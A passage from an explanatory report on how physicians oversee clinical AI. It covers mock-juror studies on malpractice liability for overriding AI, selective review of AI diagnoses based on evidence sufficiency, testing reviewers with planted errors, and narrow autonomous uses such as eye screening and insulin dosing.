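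Averages can be even less informative about rare disasters. An AI that is right more often than physicians could still occasionally recommend a dose that no physician would consider. Intensive care doctors stopped most such doses in the Imperial simulation, but a benchmark without those cases would not measure this benefit of oversight.

### Who answers for harm

The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, says AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The American Medical Association takes a similar view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

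*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that physicians have a right to decide only because it helps patients, so limiting that right would be justified if another method clearly served patients better. The paper concludes that physicians still need their autonomy because of AI's current limitations. It adds that to exercise this autonomy, they need enough information about the AI, the skill to assess its output and the freedom to deviate from it. On this view, Emanuel and colleagues' argument would succeed for any task where they could show that patients do better without a physician's check.

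Responsibility is a separate problem. American rules on payment, regulation and liability assume that a clinician supervises care, according to an epocrates summary of the essay. If software treats a patient without supervision and harms them, the patient needs someone to hold responsible, but that could be the manufacturer or the hospital. Making a physician sign every decision gives the patient someone to sue, even if the physician had little chance of noticing the mistake.

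### How lawsuits can reward deference

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Their research appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025, and Bettelheim reported on it in November 2026 in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The table shows how often the mock jurors sided with the plaintiff, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

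| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were not significantly less likely to side with the patient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, but they were much more likely to do so when the AI had been right. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when they had information about the AI's errors. When they learned how often the AI is wrong after calling a scan clear, 34.0% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 56.4% in the lung cancer case.

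AI can also affect how people judge treatment decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or nonstandard dose, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision. The researchers recruited German physicians as participants because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

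| | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating of the same dose by about 0.4 points, slightly more than the 0.3 points physicians gained by giving the standard dose. The German results were less consistent, with AI agreement significantly raising only physicians' ratings of the nonstandard dose and the public's ratings of the standard dose. The American result repeats a finding from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 American adults.

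A radiologist may be 95% sure that a spot the AI has flagged is harmless. If she dismisses it and is wrong, she may face a lawsuit in which the AI's correct warning counts against her. If she orders another scan, she is unlikely to be sued, and the patient bears most of the cost and worry. Her safest choice is to follow the AI, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong. Bernstein has the same concern about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

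The pressure to agree with the AI is stronger for false alarms than for missed abnormalities, because reporting a shadow that the AI ignored carries little legal risk. Courts also see only the disagreements that end badly. A jury may hear about the one cancer that a radiologist missed but not the 100 false alarms that she correctly dismissed before it. A court may punish overseers for overriding AI, even though Article 14 gives them the ability to do so.

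These studies measured how people reacted to short descriptions, without the evidence or deliberation of a real trial. There are also few legal precedents. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. Disclosure could make jurors more realistic about AI. A liability shield could backfire if it protected physicians who followed wrong advice but not those who wrongly overruled correct advice, because deferring to AI would then become even safer for physicians.

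### Recording the physician's judgement first

Hospitals could require physicians to record an answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence that this helps them catch errors is weak. The Imperial doctors did this and stopped most of the unsafe doses, but the Wuhan students did it too and rarely overruled ChatGPT. The heart sound experiment found no overall benefit from the practice.

It also lets the hospital see when physicians change correct answers to wrong ones, and lets physicians keep practising making judgements without help. It might protect physicians in court too. In a later study by Bernstein's group, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

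The main drawback is time, since the physician has to do the whole task before the AI can help. The method also does not suit arrangements such as g-AMIE, where the physician has only the AI's interview to work from. Its effect on error detection still needs a direct test.

### Reviewing only some cases

Physicians have more time for difficult cases if they do not check the easy ones. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations support dividing cases this way. The MASAI trial showed that AI can safely reduce the number of second readings, though a radiologist still read every mammogram.

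Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a way to choose which cases a physician should review. After a small language model finished a simulated consultation, it rated whether it had gathered enough evidence for a diagnosis, without seeing its earlier reasoning or proposed diagnosis. The system then accepted the half of cases with the highest ratings and sent the rest to a physician.

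The model correctly diagnosed 84% of 551 cases of common acute illness, and 98.9% of the 276 diagnoses the system accepted were right. About three of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with 85 of the other 275. By reviewing only those 275, physicians would have checked half the cases and had the chance to correct 97% of the errors. They would also have found an error in nearly one in three of the cases they reviewed, which might keep them more alert than reviewing thousands of correct answers.

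The system had to pass a test on a set of local cases before it could accept any cases. The researchers required 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses were right. Even if the system made no errors, a hospital would need at least 52 accepted cases for it to pass. In several harder settings, including one that covered many specialties and one without imaging, the system failed the test and sent every case to physicians.

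The drawback is that nobody checks the errors the AI makes with high confidence. At the rate above, a hospital that accepted 5,000 diagnoses a year would leave about 54 wrong ones unreviewed, and a 95% standard would permit up to 250. The researchers used existing case records and did not test how well physicians correct the cases they receive, or what happens to patients whose diagnoses nobody reviews. One of the two lead authors works for a medical device manufacturer.

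### Testing reviewers with known errors

If an AI is wrong on 1% of the 2,000 films a radiologist reads each year, she faces only 20 errors, and the hospital may never discover which ones she missed. Adding 50 known errors would give a useful estimate of her detection rate. If she caught 40, the estimate would be 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. The hospital would also need to count how often she rejects correct AI output.

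Many of the experiments planted errors in this way, which is good evidence that planted errors can measure oversight. It is much less clear whether regular tests improve oversight. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study learned the answer after every case, yet they still accepted half of the wrong advice.

Testing physicians with planted errors would take up their time and might make them distrust good output. The software would have to withdraw each planted error before it could affect a patient, and failing to do so could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the AI's own, in which case the hospital would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors.

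### Protecting time for review

Physicians cannot oversee an AI if they have no time to check its output, even when the rules require them to. In Boston, some doctors had no chance to read AMIE's summary before the appointment. Hospitals could limit how many AI outputs each physician reviews in an hour, or count review as clinical work when they set targets.

Extra review time could use up much of the time that AI saves. Three more minutes on each of 40 drafts a day would add two hours of work. The evidence that extra time improves error detection is indirect. The Imperial doctors had no time limit and did well, but the unsafe doses were easy to recognise. A direct test would give physicians different amounts of time to review the same AI output and measure both the errors they caught and the correct answers they rejected.

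### Letting AI act alone within limits

For some tasks, a hospital could let AI act without approval but restrict which patients it handles and what it can do. The Rangpur clinic did this with diabetic eye screening, which raised its specialists' productivity. The AI examined only patients without symptoms or known eye disease, and it could send them home or refer them to a specialist but not treat them.

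Adjusting insulin is another narrow task, and blood sugar readings show fairly quickly when a dose is poor. In a 2023 randomised trial described in Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it.

Such systems still make mistakes that no physician is there to correct. The AI in Rangpur, for example, missed some cases of eye disease. Physicians may also lose skill on tasks they no longer perform, which would matter if the AI failed. Many doctors would oppose the arrangement. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, none of the respondents wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

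Physicians could oversee these systems by rechecking a random sample of decisions, with the power to suspend the AI if too many are wrong. As with the supervised chats in Boston, they would need thousands of checks without an error to show that serious mistakes are very rare. Neither the clinic's productivity nor the time taken to reach an optimal insulin dose shows how often such mistakes would occur over years of routine use.
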